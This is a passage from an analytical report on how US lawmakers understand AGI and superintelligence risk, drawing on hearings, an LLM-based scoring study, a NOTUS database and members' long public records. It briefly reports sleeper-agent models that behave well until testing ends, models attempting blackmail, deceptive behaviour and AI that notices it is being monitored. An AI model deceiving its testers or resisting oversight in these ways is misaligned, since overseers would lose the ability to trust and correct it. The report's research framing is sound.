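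This was a good objection to Clark's answer, because testing offers little reassurance if a system can behave well until the tests are over. Clark conceded that researchers had built such "sleeper agents" and that checking one model for them would take a team about a month. "I am not sure I feel a lot better", Dunn said. Coders could still disagree about what Dunn feared. He specified "the Chinese AI", so he may have meant a trap that Chinese engineers would set on purpose, which would be sabotage rather than a loss of control by the system's developers.

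Johnson never mentioned AGI, but he handled a disagreement better than anyone else. He told Clark that "safety and speed are conflicting values" and asked how much getting safety right would hurt America's chances of winning. Clark rejected the premise, arguing that airbags and seat belts had helped carmakers sell more cars. "I want to believe you are right", Johnson replied. He granted that Clark was the expert, pointed out that resources were scarce, and put the same question to Mahnken, who agreed that too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down. Johnson's remarks might score a 4 or a 5 on the integrative complexity scale.

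Yet Johnson also changed Beall's warning as he repeated it. He told Beall, "You noted that if we lose this race, it could trigger a global crisis". In his spoken statement, Beall had said that a crisis might follow if any nation built superintelligence, particularly a hostile one. Johnson left out the possibility that winning the race could also cause a crisis, so although he reasoned well, he was addressing a different question from the one Beall had raised.

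Tokuda spent most of her five minutes on budget cuts at two federal agencies and on whether AI companies should help pay for the power grids they use. With little time left, she turned to something "a bit existential, if you will". She correctly described AGI as a precursor to superintelligence. She said people were still struggling to manage today's AI, though it was probably the simplest they would ever have to deal with. She then asked questions about China, Russia or the United States itself losing control of AI.

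A strict coder would say that Tokuda named an outcome without giving a mechanism, while a more generous one would accept her comparison with today's systems as the start of an argument. Coders cannot assess her follow-up because her time ran out, she asked for written answers, and the transcript does not include them. Marking her "no" would penalise her for running out of time, although she had chosen to leave the subject until last.

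Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who has an AI bill with Representative Ted Lieu of California, explained the mechanism most clearly that day, without using the terms "AGI" or "superintelligence". He said programmers once wrote every rule that software followed, but with AI "the system itself effectively writes the rules". He understood that AI systems would soon do their own research and development, and solve problems "in ways sometimes that we can't control".

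Moran, however, asked how the United States could harness automated AI research while keeping China from doing the same, and what red line China must not cross. Clark warned that nobody would want an AI system to design its own successor if it occasionally tries blackmail. Beall put the red line at any AGI-level system that could build its successors, and called for government testing. Moran said "I absolutely agree", compared the moment to America's rise as a superpower, and repeated that the country had to win. Beall's red line applies to American systems as much as to Chinese ones. Moran may have accepted that, or he may have thought it applied only to China, since that was what he had asked about.

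Transformer wrote that week that the hearing's questions came from "people who seem to actually understand the technology". That description fits Dunn and Moran best, and it fits Johnson only if understanding the race to build the technology counts as understanding the technology.

A keyword search of the transcript would produce a different list of informed members. Only four of the fourteen speakers, Krishnamoorthi, Dunn, Tokuda and Torres, said "AGI" or "superintelligence". The search would miss Moran's explanation and Khanna's questions about whether third-party checks should be mandatory for some high-risk uses of AI, who would design the tests, and by when. Clark thought a mandate was premature but said that standard tests should ideally exist within a year.

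Many of these answers are debatable, so at least two people should code each statement independently and report how often they agree. Raw agreement overstates their reliability, because two coders who both say "yes" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Suppose two coders agree on 80 of 100 statements and each answers "yes" 70 times. Chance alone would give 58 agreements (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58), so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the June hearing, kappa would probably be high for "Does the member attach a policy?" and much lower for "Does the member name a causal mechanism?"

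### What senators took for granted

Coding each member's statements separately can miss assumptions that everyone in the room shares. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) looks for such assumptions in about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held the hearings in 2023 and 2024, and at one of them Blumenthal read Altman's warning back to him. Leach grouped passages of one to six lines by theme, looking for ideas that industry witnesses voiced and senators then took up. The paper counts ten industry witnesses out of sixteen, but elsewhere it gives the total as 21.

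Three ideas recurred in the hearings. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman told the senators that AI tools might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses" without repeating Altman's caveat. The second idea was that nobody can stop AI. A scientist from the chipmaker Nvidia said that the genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, also said it could not be put back. The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, was that American companies build AI that carries American values and that strict rules would hand the lead to China.

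The method suits the question of where senators get their ideas, but Leach gives representative examples without counting how many senators held each view. The analysis also began from theories about how industry shapes what people believe to be in their interest, and a coder who starts there is likely to find that influence. For example, Leach takes Blumenthal's remark that a pause in AI development was not going to happen as a belief that the technology is inevitable. But Blumenthal's reason was that companies were in a gold rush with few law enforcers around, so the remark could equally be a forecast about business and politics. A senator might make the same forecast while wishing that a pause were possible.

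Even so, the findings show a gap in the five-question scheme. A member could use the term AGI correctly, name a mechanism, admit uncertainty and propose a bill without ever having considered whether companies should build it. To catch this, a coder would have to note which options the member rules out and whether they give a reason.

### The roundtable of April 2026

Two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee held a joint roundtable on 16 April 2026. Rep. Eric Burlison's office announced it in *Burlison and Timmons Announce Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Influencing American Prosperity* (2026) as a discussion of growth, productivity, competitiveness and defence. One invited speaker, Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, kept to those topics. According to ITIF's *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power*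 (2026), he told members that raising productivity growth by one percentage point a year would make the American economy 22 percent larger by 2045.

The Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report that Newsday also carried, describes many members as openly worried about Mythos. Anthropic had limited this model to selected customers because it seemed able to break into bank and government agency systems. Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, accepted that AI was "not going anywhere", then asked whether anyone on the panel believed the country "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

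Atkinson answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously because people needed to know much more about how the models worked. Representative Maxwell Frost of Florida, the senior Democrat on one of the subcommittees, expected AI to cure diseases and help the economy, but he had no faith that Congress would adopt sensible rules. In ten years, he said, "the house is on fire". Min feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not start thinking about the challenges AI creates.

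Crane's question was more direct than any that members asked in June 2025, but it would score lower for understanding because he named no mechanism or policy. He was open about uncertainty, and Park's workers might have classed the question as a request for expert opinion, unless they thought he was asking for effect. Frost's remark is mainly about Congress, and Min's could refer to unemployment as easily as to superintelligence. A news report quotes single sentences and leaves out most of the exchange around them, so it can show that members were alarmed but not how they handled the answers.

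Like the senators in Leach's study, Crane treated AI as something nobody would stop, but he also wondered whether it was leading to destruction. If both were true, Congress would urgently need to know what it could do short of stopping AI. Atkinson suggested one answer, which was research into how the models work.

### Whose words they are, and who gets to speak

Aides helped prepare some of what members said in the June hearing. Krishnamoorthi said that his staff had asked both Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek for a blog post promoting eating disorders, and he displayed the results on posters. He also asked Clark whether Claude could guess what a person had left out of a diary. He explained that he already knew the answer because Clark had told members about it at an earlier meeting, so the purpose of the question was to put the answer on the record. Moran's account of how AI writes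 its own rules may also have come from a briefing. His reaction to Beall's answer is better evidence of his own thinking, but it is also the most ambiguous thing he said.

Members get much of their vocabulary from witnesses. Tokuda credited Beall's testimony when she called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats. Crane had also heard such ideas before he asked about destruction, at Mace's hearing in September 2025. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation testified there that building AGI and superintelligence was the explicit goal of every leading American AI company, and that AI systems might soon help build their own successors. According to the House Oversight Committee, Burlison and Representative John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, also attended that hearing. Both spoke at the April roundtable, where Beall was a panelist.

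Ban, Park and You (2022), in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, collected records of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings since 1960, or about ten per hearing. Members can pick up terms from these witnesses, so a member who uses a term correctly just after an expert witness has used it has shown only that they were listening. Using it correctly months later, with a different witness, is stronger evidence that they understand it.

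Official transcripts also contain mistakes. The June transcript attributes "Yes, sir, it could definitely do that" to Johnson, though the reply plainly came from a witness. A program scoring the transcript would credit him with an expert's answer about who would control data centres abroad.

The largest limitation is that members can ask questions only at hearings of their own committees, or by invitation. Two of the sixteen members who attended in June 2025 said nothing, and more than 400 other members of the House were not there. Party leaders choose who sits on a select committee, so the members who spoke were not a random sample either. A representative on the Agriculture Committee could understand loss of control better than anyone at the hearing but never get the chance to question a witness about it.

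## Scoring the public record of every member

Hearings show how a few dozen members handle the subject, but most members leave some public record on AI in speeches, bills, press releases, interviews and posts. Comparing all 535 members requires reducing that record to numbers or categories. The easiest way is to count how often each member mentions AI.

### What a count of mentions measures

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) publishes counts of congressional mentions of AI in its yearly AI Index. The *2021 AI Index Report* (Zhang, Mishra, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2021) found that mentions of AI in the congressional record more than tripled between the 115th Congress (2017–18) and the 116th (2019–20). The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Stanford HAI, 2025) counted 136 mentions in the committee reports of the 118th Congress (2023–24),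 83.8% more than in the previous Congress. Members proposed 221 AI bills in 2024, up from 171 in 2023, and passed four.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the newest edition, measures congressional attention by counting witnesses at AI hearings. There were 5 in 2017 and 18 in 2022. The number rose to 131 in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and was 102 in 2025.

Congress clearly pays far more attention to AI than it used to, but it may not understand AI any better. A count of mentions is a reasonable measure of attention, but it has poor construct validity as a measure of awareness, meaning that it does not capture awareness well. A member who brings up AI in forty speeches about crop insurance will score higher than one who gives a single careful speech about loss of control.

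HAI's counting rules make the problem worse. For its international comparison, HAI searches legislative minutes for the phrase "artificial intelligence" and counts each session once, however often the phrase occurs. A day-long debate on superintelligence therefore counts the same as a passing mention of AI. HAI also sorts hearing witnesses into twelve subjects, such as energy, health and national security, but has no separate category for AGI or loss of control.

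Totals can also change because the counting method changes. The 2025 edition counted 27 AI-related laws in the United States from 2016 to 2024. The 2026 edition used a different method and counted 25 from 2016 to 2025, a lower total for a period one year longer.

Some of the words in the record may not be a member's own. In the summer of 2026, Luna's office filed an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment's summary began with a garbled line ending in "Claude responded:". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, an aide had pasted in a chatbot's answer, time stamp included. Decker ran the Congressional Record through an AI-text detector and estimated in *Who Uses AI in Congress?* that AI had generated 25% of the documents submitted in the latest three months. The AI-written speeches were more socially progressive than the legislators' own ideology would predict. If that estimate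 is right, anyone who scores the record will sometimes be scoring text that a chatbot wrote.

### One model to search, another to score

*What Washington Says About AGI*, published in January 2026, tried to measure what members' statements mean. Its author used one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for every sitting member's public statements on AI, and another, GPT-4o, to score each member on three scales: how "AGI-pilled" they were (slang for taking the prospect of AGI seriously), how concerned about existential risk, and how focused on competition with China. The author then plotted the scores against ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that tracks Congress. The project cost a few hundred dollars.

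Claude found no substantial quotes on AI from 151 members, about 28% of Congress, and the plots omit them. Among the rest, few took AGI seriously, and *What Washington Says About AGI* found no obvious party split among those who did. The existential-risk scores looked "mostly like noise" when plotted against ideology, although most of the members with the highest scores were Democrats. China was prominent in both parties' statements, and the most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to focus exclusively on it.

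The author also thought that moderates seemed less worried about existential risk than members at either extreme, but warned that the sample was small. One reader pointed out that Congress has few moderates and few worried members, so a plot would show very few worried moderates even if ideology made no difference. For example, if 10% of every group were worried, a group of 40 moderates would include 4 worried members, while each wing of 170 members would include 17.

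A separate problem with the China scale is that it combines how much a member cares about China with how little they care about anything else. A score of 0 means that the member does not mention China or does not think it relevant to AI, 50 means that China is one motive among several, and 100 means that it is the only motive and that the member treats an AI race as a serious concern. A member who fears both a Chinese victory and human extinction would score around 50, as would one who mentions China once in a speech about jobs.

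The author acknowledged that the scores were noisy and described one step taken to reduce the noise. A language model produces a probability for each possible next piece of text, so GPT-4o might give a 70% chance of answering "90" and a 30% chance of answering "30". The program averaged the possible answers, weighted by probability, instead of using a single one. In this invented case, the average is 72. Averaging removes some of the random variation, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently. It can also hide ambiguity, because a 72 might mean that the model rated the member as fairly aware or that it split its probability between two opposite readings.

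### The members it named

The study found that "roughly 20" members took AGI seriously and listed 21: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Sanders, an independent. The table groups them by the concern the study attributed to each.

| Concern, according to the study | Democrats and Sanders | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Blumenthal, Foster, Krishnamoorthi, Lieu, Sanders, Sherman, Tokuda, Wasserman Schultz | Hawley, Moran |
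| Safety, with a qualification | Beyer, Murphy | Crenshaw, Rounds |
| Mainly or only the race with China | Slotkin | Burlison, Crawford, Guthrie, Mace, Ricketts, Westerman |

The groupings are rough. The study said that Moran was still very focused on China and that it had very few statements from Tokuda. It described Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut as more concerned about jobs and AI's spiritual effects, and Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota as concerned about people misusing the technology.

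Eight of the eleven Democrats and independents are in the first row, compared with two of the ten Republicans. If party made no difference, a split at least this lopsided would occur about 3% of the time. That calculation assumes the labels are correct, and judging by the quotes printed beside them, they may not be.

### Testing the labels against the quotes

The study printed a quote under almost every member's name. If the labels are accurate, many of these quotes should mention AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, or at least a danger associated with such AI.

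| What the quote under the member's name mentions | Members |
|---|---|
| AGI, or intelligence beyond the human level | Krishnamoorthi (D), Ricketts (R), Sherman (D), Tokuda (D) |
| Extinction, deceptive AI, loss of control or automated AI research, but not human-level AI | Beyer (D), Foster (D), Moran (R), Sanders (I), Wasserman Schultz (D) |
| None of these | Blumenthal (D), Burlison (R), Crawford (R), Guthrie (R), Hawley (R), Lieu (D), Mace (R), Murphy (D), Rounds (R), Slotkin (D), Westerman (R) |
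| No quote | Crenshaw (R) |

More than half of the members have a quote that could have come from someone who had never heard of AGI. Burlison calls AI "one of the most consequential technology transformations of the century", which could describe self-driving lorries. Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, compares winning the "war for AI" with keeping the dollar as the world's reserve currency. Rounds warns that bad actors could use AI to create pandemics, a serious danger that doesn't depend on human-level AI. Hawley's quote, "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist", does not mention AI. For Representative Dan Crenshaw of Texas, the evidence is a podcast he recorded in 2023 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone.

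A label can be right even when the quote under a member's name is weak, because the labels draw on more than that one line. The author published a file with everything Claude found. Elsewhere in the study, Representative Ted Lieu says that AI could "destroy the world, literally". Mace talked about AGI at her September 2025 hearing, though she confused it with the singularity. Blumenthal read Altman's extinction warning aloud in 2023. These members may well belong on the list, but readers have to trust the labels or search the file themselves.

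The quotes matter most for the finding about party. The named members divide evenly between the parties only if talk of a race with China counts as taking AGI seriously. If the list kept only the nine members whose printed quote mentions human-level AI or one of the related dangers, it would contain six Democrats, Sanders and two Republicans. Adding Mace and Lieu based on their other statements would make it seven Democrats, Sanders and three Republicans. A sample this small, drawn from quotes the author happened to choose, can't establish a party gap, but it makes the apparent balance much less certain.

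The list also leaves out members it might have included. Of the four members who said "AGI" or "superintelligence" at the June 2025 hearing, Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda appear on it, but Torres and Dunn do not. It is hard to see why the list includes Representative Rick Crawford of Arkansas for a general remark about a race with China but excludes Torres, who spoke of a race to superintelligence.

Obernolte's absence is easier to explain, because a scale of how "AGI-pilled" members are rewards belief as well as knowledge, so an informed sceptic should score low. The scale combines whether a member has heard the claim, can state it and finds it plausible, and readers cannot tell from a single score which of these a member lacks.

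### Old quotes and missing context

In the quote, Sherman predicts "new species possessing intelligence which surpasses our own" and says the last such arrival went badly for the Neanderthals. It comes from *Congressman Sherman Speech on Artificial Intelligence* (Sherman, 2007), which he gave in December 2007 and updated in October 2013. In the full text, he worries about genetic engineers as much as computer engineers, and imagines a 2,000-pound mammal bred to beat people's grandchildren on the law school admission test. He thought the most likely outcome was a combination of drugs, DNA enhancements and computer implants. The quote is about superhuman intelligence, but not necessarily intelligence that is artificial in the usual sense.

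Rep. Brad Sherman's office has a web page that puts February 2007 above a speech whose text dates it to December, so a program that copied the date at the top would get it wrong. The timing of his forecast also matters. In the speech he expected the new species "in our lifetime", but in *Issues of the Day* (Sherman, 2023) he told the House that the issue would not affect people until the second half of the century. He has also reused the line about Neanderthals, for example in a UCLA commencement address that his office published, so three versions of the passage would not be three independent pieces of evidence.

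Mace's line that if America falls behind China "all other risks will seem tame by comparison" comes from a December 2023 statement, which the House Oversight Committee published in full as *Mace Opens Hearing on White House Policy on AI* (2023). The "other risks" she had just listed were cyberattacks, loss of privacy, faked sexual images of children, biased algorithms and the use of AI to make biological weapons. Most of the statement was about how federal agencies should use AI and recruit experts, and none of it was about human-level systems. The committee published the remarks "as prepared for delivery", so an aide may have written the line.

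Krishnamoorthi's quote about his AGI Safety Act is much better supported by its context. In the June 2025 transcript, he defines AGI in the same opening statement (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The study printed both members' quotes in the same format, without showing that one came from a discussion of AGI and the other from a discussion of government procurement and hiring.

The author checked many quotes against their sources and reported very few fabricated quotes and at least one minor mistake. But checking the wording doesn't show whether an accurate quote reflects what the member thinks now.

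### Sorting members by hand

In 2026, Anusha Mathur, an editor at the Washington news outlet NOTUS, built a database by a more traditional method, gathering public statements and bills from as many members as possible and sorting the members into those generally critical of AI, generally positive, or mixed. Mathur usually classed members as critical if they sponsored a bill for more safeguards, such as the GUARDRAILS Act, which would preserve state regulation of AI, and as positive if they argued for deregulation to advance AI.

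The database covers 256 members, but Mathur's party totals of 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents add up to 255. Either the total is one too high or the breakdown omits a member, a discrepancy too small to affect the main result. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive and fewer than 15% critical, while nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical and fewer than 15% positive.

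Mathur then emailed every member to ask whether the classification was right, which the January study had not done. Ten agreed to interviews and 38 sent statements. Democratic press aides also called, texted and wrote to object to the word "critical", saying that their bosses had a nuanced view or thought about AI holistically. Mathur's first version had put 12 more Democrats, about 9% of the 134, in the critical group. Without the changes, the critical share would have been close to 69%, about the same as the positive share among Republicans.

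Min was one of the Democrats whose classification changed. Mathur had classified him as critical because of his warning about "a revolution on our hands" at the April 2026 roundtable. After the email, Min sent a statement that called AI innovation "exciting in so many ways" and said Congress should also address safety and the effects on workers. Mathur then reclassified Min as mixed.

Min's two statements are compatible. According to his office's account, his warning applied only if Congress neglected the subject, and someone excited about AI could say the same. The first label may therefore have been a mistake based on one vivid sentence, and Min's reply a correction. Or Min may be as worried as he sounded in April but not have wanted to appear in a public database as an opponent of AI. He would have had reason to send the reply in either case, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

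Mathur saw a broader pattern of Democrats who were uncomfortable about seeming fully anti-AI. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told NOTUS that AI interests were putting "a tremendous amount of money" into the election and that this affected members. The word "critical" may also have prompted some of the objections, because politicians are more likely to mind sounding negative than being called "positive". But none of the Republicans labelled critical objected, and the only Republican office that asked for a change wanted to move from mixed to positive. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because there were at most 17 critical Republicans and some, like Hawley, have attracted attention for criticising AI.

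Most members' labels still describe Mathur's reading of the public record, but those changed after a reply describe how the member's office wanted them to appear once it had seen the first label. Keeping both labels in separate columns would have preserved the original measurement, and comparing them would have helped show how members wish to appear.

### Awareness of AGI and favour towards AI

The January study found no clear party split and the NOTUS database found a wide one, but they measured different things. The January study measured how seriously members take AGI, and the NOTUS database measured whether they are for or against AI as it affects the country now. Suppose that 10% of each party takes AGI seriously, while 60% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans are critical of AI in general. A survey on AGI would correctly find no party difference, and a survey on AI in general would correctly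 find a large one.

The members who spoke to NOTUS mostly talked about the present. Representative Chellie Pingree, a Maine Democrat, was concerned about constituents losing their jobs. Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, mentioned the cost of data centres and chatbots that say dangerous things to children. By contrast, Representative Tom McClintock, a California Republican, expected "a quantum leap in the quality of life" and wanted as little government involvement as possible. Mathur could classify all of them without knowing their views on superintelligence.

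Taking AGI seriously also does little to predict which side a member will take. Ricketts describes AGI as a possible finish line in a race he wants America to win, while Foster worries that the systems will deceive their builders. The two sources do agree that Republicans talk more about competition and Democrats more about harm. That division appears in the January study's existential-risk and China scores, which are closer to what Mathur measured.

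### Why a good test can produce a bad list

Even an accurate scoring method can give misleading results when the trait it looks for is rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 27 of the 535 members, about 5%, are truly aware of advanced AI. A language model flags 80% of the aware members (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 97% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

| | Flagged as aware | Not flagged | Total |
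|---|---|---|---|
| Truly aware | 22 | 5 | 27 |
| Not aware | 15 | 493 | 508 |
| Total | 37 | 498 | 535 |

The model wrongly flags only 3% of the 508 unaware members, but those roughly 15 people make up about 41% of the 37 names on its list.

Improving specificity helps more than improving sensitivity. If the model found every aware member but still wrongly flagged 3% of the others, false positives would make up 36% of the list. If it still missed a fifth of the aware members but wrongly flagged only 1% of the others, false positives would make up 19%. The most useful improvement to a list of members who take AGI seriously would be a strict rule about what does not count, such as general enthusiasm for beating China.

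Overall accuracy would hide the problem. The model in the example is right about 96% of members, but a program that flagged nobody would be right about 95%. *Introducing HALC* (2025), which tests language models as coders of online comments, warns that accuracy is misleading when one category dominates. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) recommends measuring the error rate for each category separately, on a sample with trusted labels.

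Researchers who know those error rates can correct the total by subtracting the false-positive rate from the share of members flagged, then dividing by the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. In the example, that gives (6.9% − 3%) / (80% − 3%), or about 5%, which matches the true figure of 27 members. But researchers still can't tell which 15 names are wrong, and the correction will distort comparisons between parties if mistakes are more common in one of them. A model that counted talk of a race with China as awareness of AGI would make more mistakes about Republicans, and could make the parties look evenly balanced when they are not.

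Members whom a search misses are harder to find than false positives, because nobody thinks to check them. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that when he arrived in Congress he asked Nancy Pelosi, who was stepping down as Speaker, what she still hoped to do. She told him that AI was the most important issue Congress would face. Pelosi may have meant AI in general rather than AGI, but the conversation was private, so a search of public statements could not have picked up her remark.

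### What validation would require

Language models can score political text well. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), five models rated the partisanship of 250 news segments that people had already rated. The scores from GPT-4o and two other proprietary models accounted for about 82% to 84% of the variation in the human scores, and those from two open-weight models for about 75%. The January study used GPT-4o to score Congress. But partisanship is a familiar idea with decades of commentary for a model to learn from, whereas awareness of AGI is neither familiar nor well defined. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) reviews mixed results. GPT-4 did better than experts and online workers on political Twitter messages, but models did consistently worse than people at identifying how a text frames an issue.

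The study's two-stage design has worked well elsewhere. *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (2026) also used AI agents to gather evidence and language models to code it, and tested the stages separately. Given the same text and instructions, the models coded at least as well as trained people. The agents also found substantially more verified information on the open web than Wikipedia biographies contained. However, that paper coded facts, such as where a politician worked in 1998, while deciding whether a remark about China shows awareness of AGI depends on how awareness is defined. Testing the stages separately would still help with Congress, because it would show whether a wrong score came from a missing quote or from the model misreading one.

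Validation would begin by recording each quote's date, link and surrounding passage, and whether the member was reading from a text or answering a question. Coders could then exclude Sherman's 2007 speech from a measure of current views, or give it less weight, and mark Mace's 2023 line as a prepared remark.

At least two people should then score the quotes without seeing the member's name or party, the model's score or each other's answers. Scoring separately makes it possible to measure how often they agree. *Introducing HALC* could not report this because its three authors produced their expert labels by coding together and negotiating any disagreements. GPT-4o's score for Foster may partly reflect his reputation, since its training data probably include articles that describe him as a physicist worried about AI. Running the model again with names and parties removed would show how much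 that reputation affects the score.

Krippendorff's alpha is a better choice than Cohen's kappa for measuring agreement between coders who score on a scale from 0 to 100, because it can handle several coders and treats a gap of 10 points as a smaller disagreement than a gap of 80. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

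Using several models is no substitute for human coders. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) points out that language models are not independent and often share political leanings, so a high alpha can hide an error they all make. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats agreement between models as evidence of reliability, not accuracy, and recommends sending contested cases to experts. If five models all scored Guthrie's remark about the dollar as awareness of AGI, human coders would still have to decide whether they were right.

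Human coders would also need to read the records of members the model did not flag, because checking only the flagged names would reveal false positives but not misses. A random sample would not help much, since 100 members would include only about five who were aware if the true rate were 5%. It would be simplest to code everyone with a usable record. Claude found quotes for about 384 members, so at half an hour per member, two coders who each read every record would need about 380 hours in total, which is feasible for a university team.

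Finally, researchers should repeat the entire process several times, including the web search. The study suggests rerunning the scoring with a more detailed prompt, but a new search might also find different quotes. If a member's label depends on which quotes the search finds, it should not be treated as firm. At about $300 a run, ten runs would cost about $3,000.

Fixing a cut-off date for each run would also let researchers measure change. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that an Anthropic researcher's resignation and warning jolted some lawmakers that September, eight months after the study appeared. Applying the same search and scoring instructions to statements from before and after the warning could show which members started talking about AGI only afterwards and which were already doing so.

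## Members whose views can be followed over years

A score like those in the January 2026 study summarizes a member's whole record, so it can't show whether a view lasted, changed for a good reason or put the member at any disadvantage. Six members have long enough public records to examine these questions: Sherman, Foster, Beyer, Lieu, Sanders and Hawley. They are not a representative sample, since they drew attention by talking about AI.

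### Brad Sherman

Sherman has the longest record by far. On 17 May 2000, near the end of a House speech about trade with China and the World Bank, he raised a topic that he said "has me stumped". He called it engineered intelligence and said people might one day invent machines considerably smarter than themselves (Congressional Record, 2000). His staff had advised him to leave the topic alone because "you will look weird". He proposed a national commission to study the ethics and repeated the idea in a speech on 6 June. In that second speech, he mentioned a book called *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he admitted he had not had a chance to read (Congressional Record, 2000).

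Sherman had better arguments in his 2007 speech. He said that intelligent computers would help people build still more intelligent ones, "a positive feedback loop". He answered the objection that a computer in a box can't hurt anyone by saying that some human would sell it hands in return for a good stock tip. He also distinguished intelligence from ambition, by which he meant a survival instinct and a desire to affect the world. As an example, he said that his washing machine didn't seem to care whether he turned it off, but his pet mouse did. He argued that evolution had made animals ambitious because creatures that didn't try to survive died out, whereas a brilliant computer might want nothing. He had urged DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build computers without ambition.

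In April 2023 Sherman proposed spending 10% of all AI research money on preventing and detecting self-awareness, will and ambition. He added that researchers should perhaps check whether an AI knew they were monitoring it. Dunn raised much the same problem in June 2025.

At a congressional hearing by January 2026, Sherman had held up and recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and the researcher Nate Soares. His office says he developed his AI research bill in consultation with Soares, so some of the bill's content may be borrowed. But Sherman was making the book's central argument many years before it existed, and people who campaign on extinction risk were surprised to learn how long he had been making it.

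His forecasts have been much less steady than his concern.

| When Sherman spoke | Forecast | Date it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | A self-aware computer far more intelligent than people in roughly three decades | About 2035 |
| 2007 | Experts at a 2003 hearing expected a computer to exceed human intelligence in roughly 25 years | About 2028 |
| April 2023 | The issue "will not affect us until the second half of this century" | After 2050 |
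| In material on his recent bill | Sam Altman and others predict that AI will pass human intelligence within a few years | Around 2030 |

Rep. Brad Sherman gave his latest date in 2023, even though ChatGPT had just led many researchers to choose earlier ones. He did so because two MIT professors had just told House members that chatbots were a bit like parrots. In a graduation speech published in his office's *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later* (2026), he quoted his 2005 forecast and joked that he was obviously a prophet, but left out the 2023 forecast.

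That speech contains a more serious inconsistency. Sherman told the graduates that the most powerful computers built so far "don't seem to care if you unplug them". He had been saying something similar for nearly twenty years, and it was true in 2007. But by 2026 Anthropic had published its blackmail experiments, and the material on Sherman's own bill cites AI models "plotting to murder". He seems to have added the new evidence to his bill without revising the speech. His habit of reusing text makes this more likely. *Engineered Intelligence* (Sherman, 2019), a statement for the House Science Committee, begins with the same paragraphs as the 2007 speech.

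The rival explanation is that Sherman enjoys talking about the distant future, and AI is only one of his subjects. In the 2000 speeches he spent at least as long on intelligent dogs as on computers. In 2008, when he chaired a subcommittee on nonproliferation, he held a hearing on human genetic modification. He opened the hearing by asking when people should be allowed to use genetic technology to enhance human abilities, according to the Center for Genetics and Society, a group that follows the ethics of genetics. He put his May 2000 speech in the appendix of the hearing record, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Genetics and Other Human Modification Technologies* (2008).

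Still, Sherman had little to gain politically from the subject for most of those years. Wonkette's *Brad Sherman*, an undated post on a satirical blog, made fun of him for asking the Science Committee to support research on keeping supercomputers free of ambition. Mockery does little harm to a member with a safe seat, but most members haven't faced even that over the subject. He has also become more precise. The AI systems of concern in his June 2026 proposal, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, include any that could cause "widespread loss of human oversight or control", whether or not they are self-aware. His record strongly supports the view that his concern is stable and that he reached it largely on his own, and more weakly supports the view that he keeps up with the evidence.

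### Bill Foster and Don Beyer

Foster programmed neural networks, the kind of system behind today's AI, at the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory in the 1990s, and was among the first scientists to use them to study particle physics. He has said that he followed the exponential growth of AI for decades, so growth alone can't explain why his worry rose sharply only over about five years. His analogy with evolution can't explain the timing either, because he could have noticed it at any time. Language models, however, had recently begun to behave in ways that looked deceptive.

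This is how a considered view should change: a new observation makes an old argument more persuasive. But the evidence for when Foster changed his mind is his own recollection, and people often misremember what they used to think. His worry also grew in years when worry about AI was growing almost everywhere. A dated statement from before the change, explaining why he was not worried, would help to settle whether he was responding to the evidence or to the growing worry around him. There is little sign that his view has hurt him, since voters expect a physicist to talk about technology.

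Beyer has more clearly devoted time to the subject. He was already studying for a master's degree in machine learning in January 2023, and three years later, at 75, he was still enrolled at George Mason University in Virginia. That is more work than a member would need to do just to sound informed, since an aide could write a two-page memo for that purpose.

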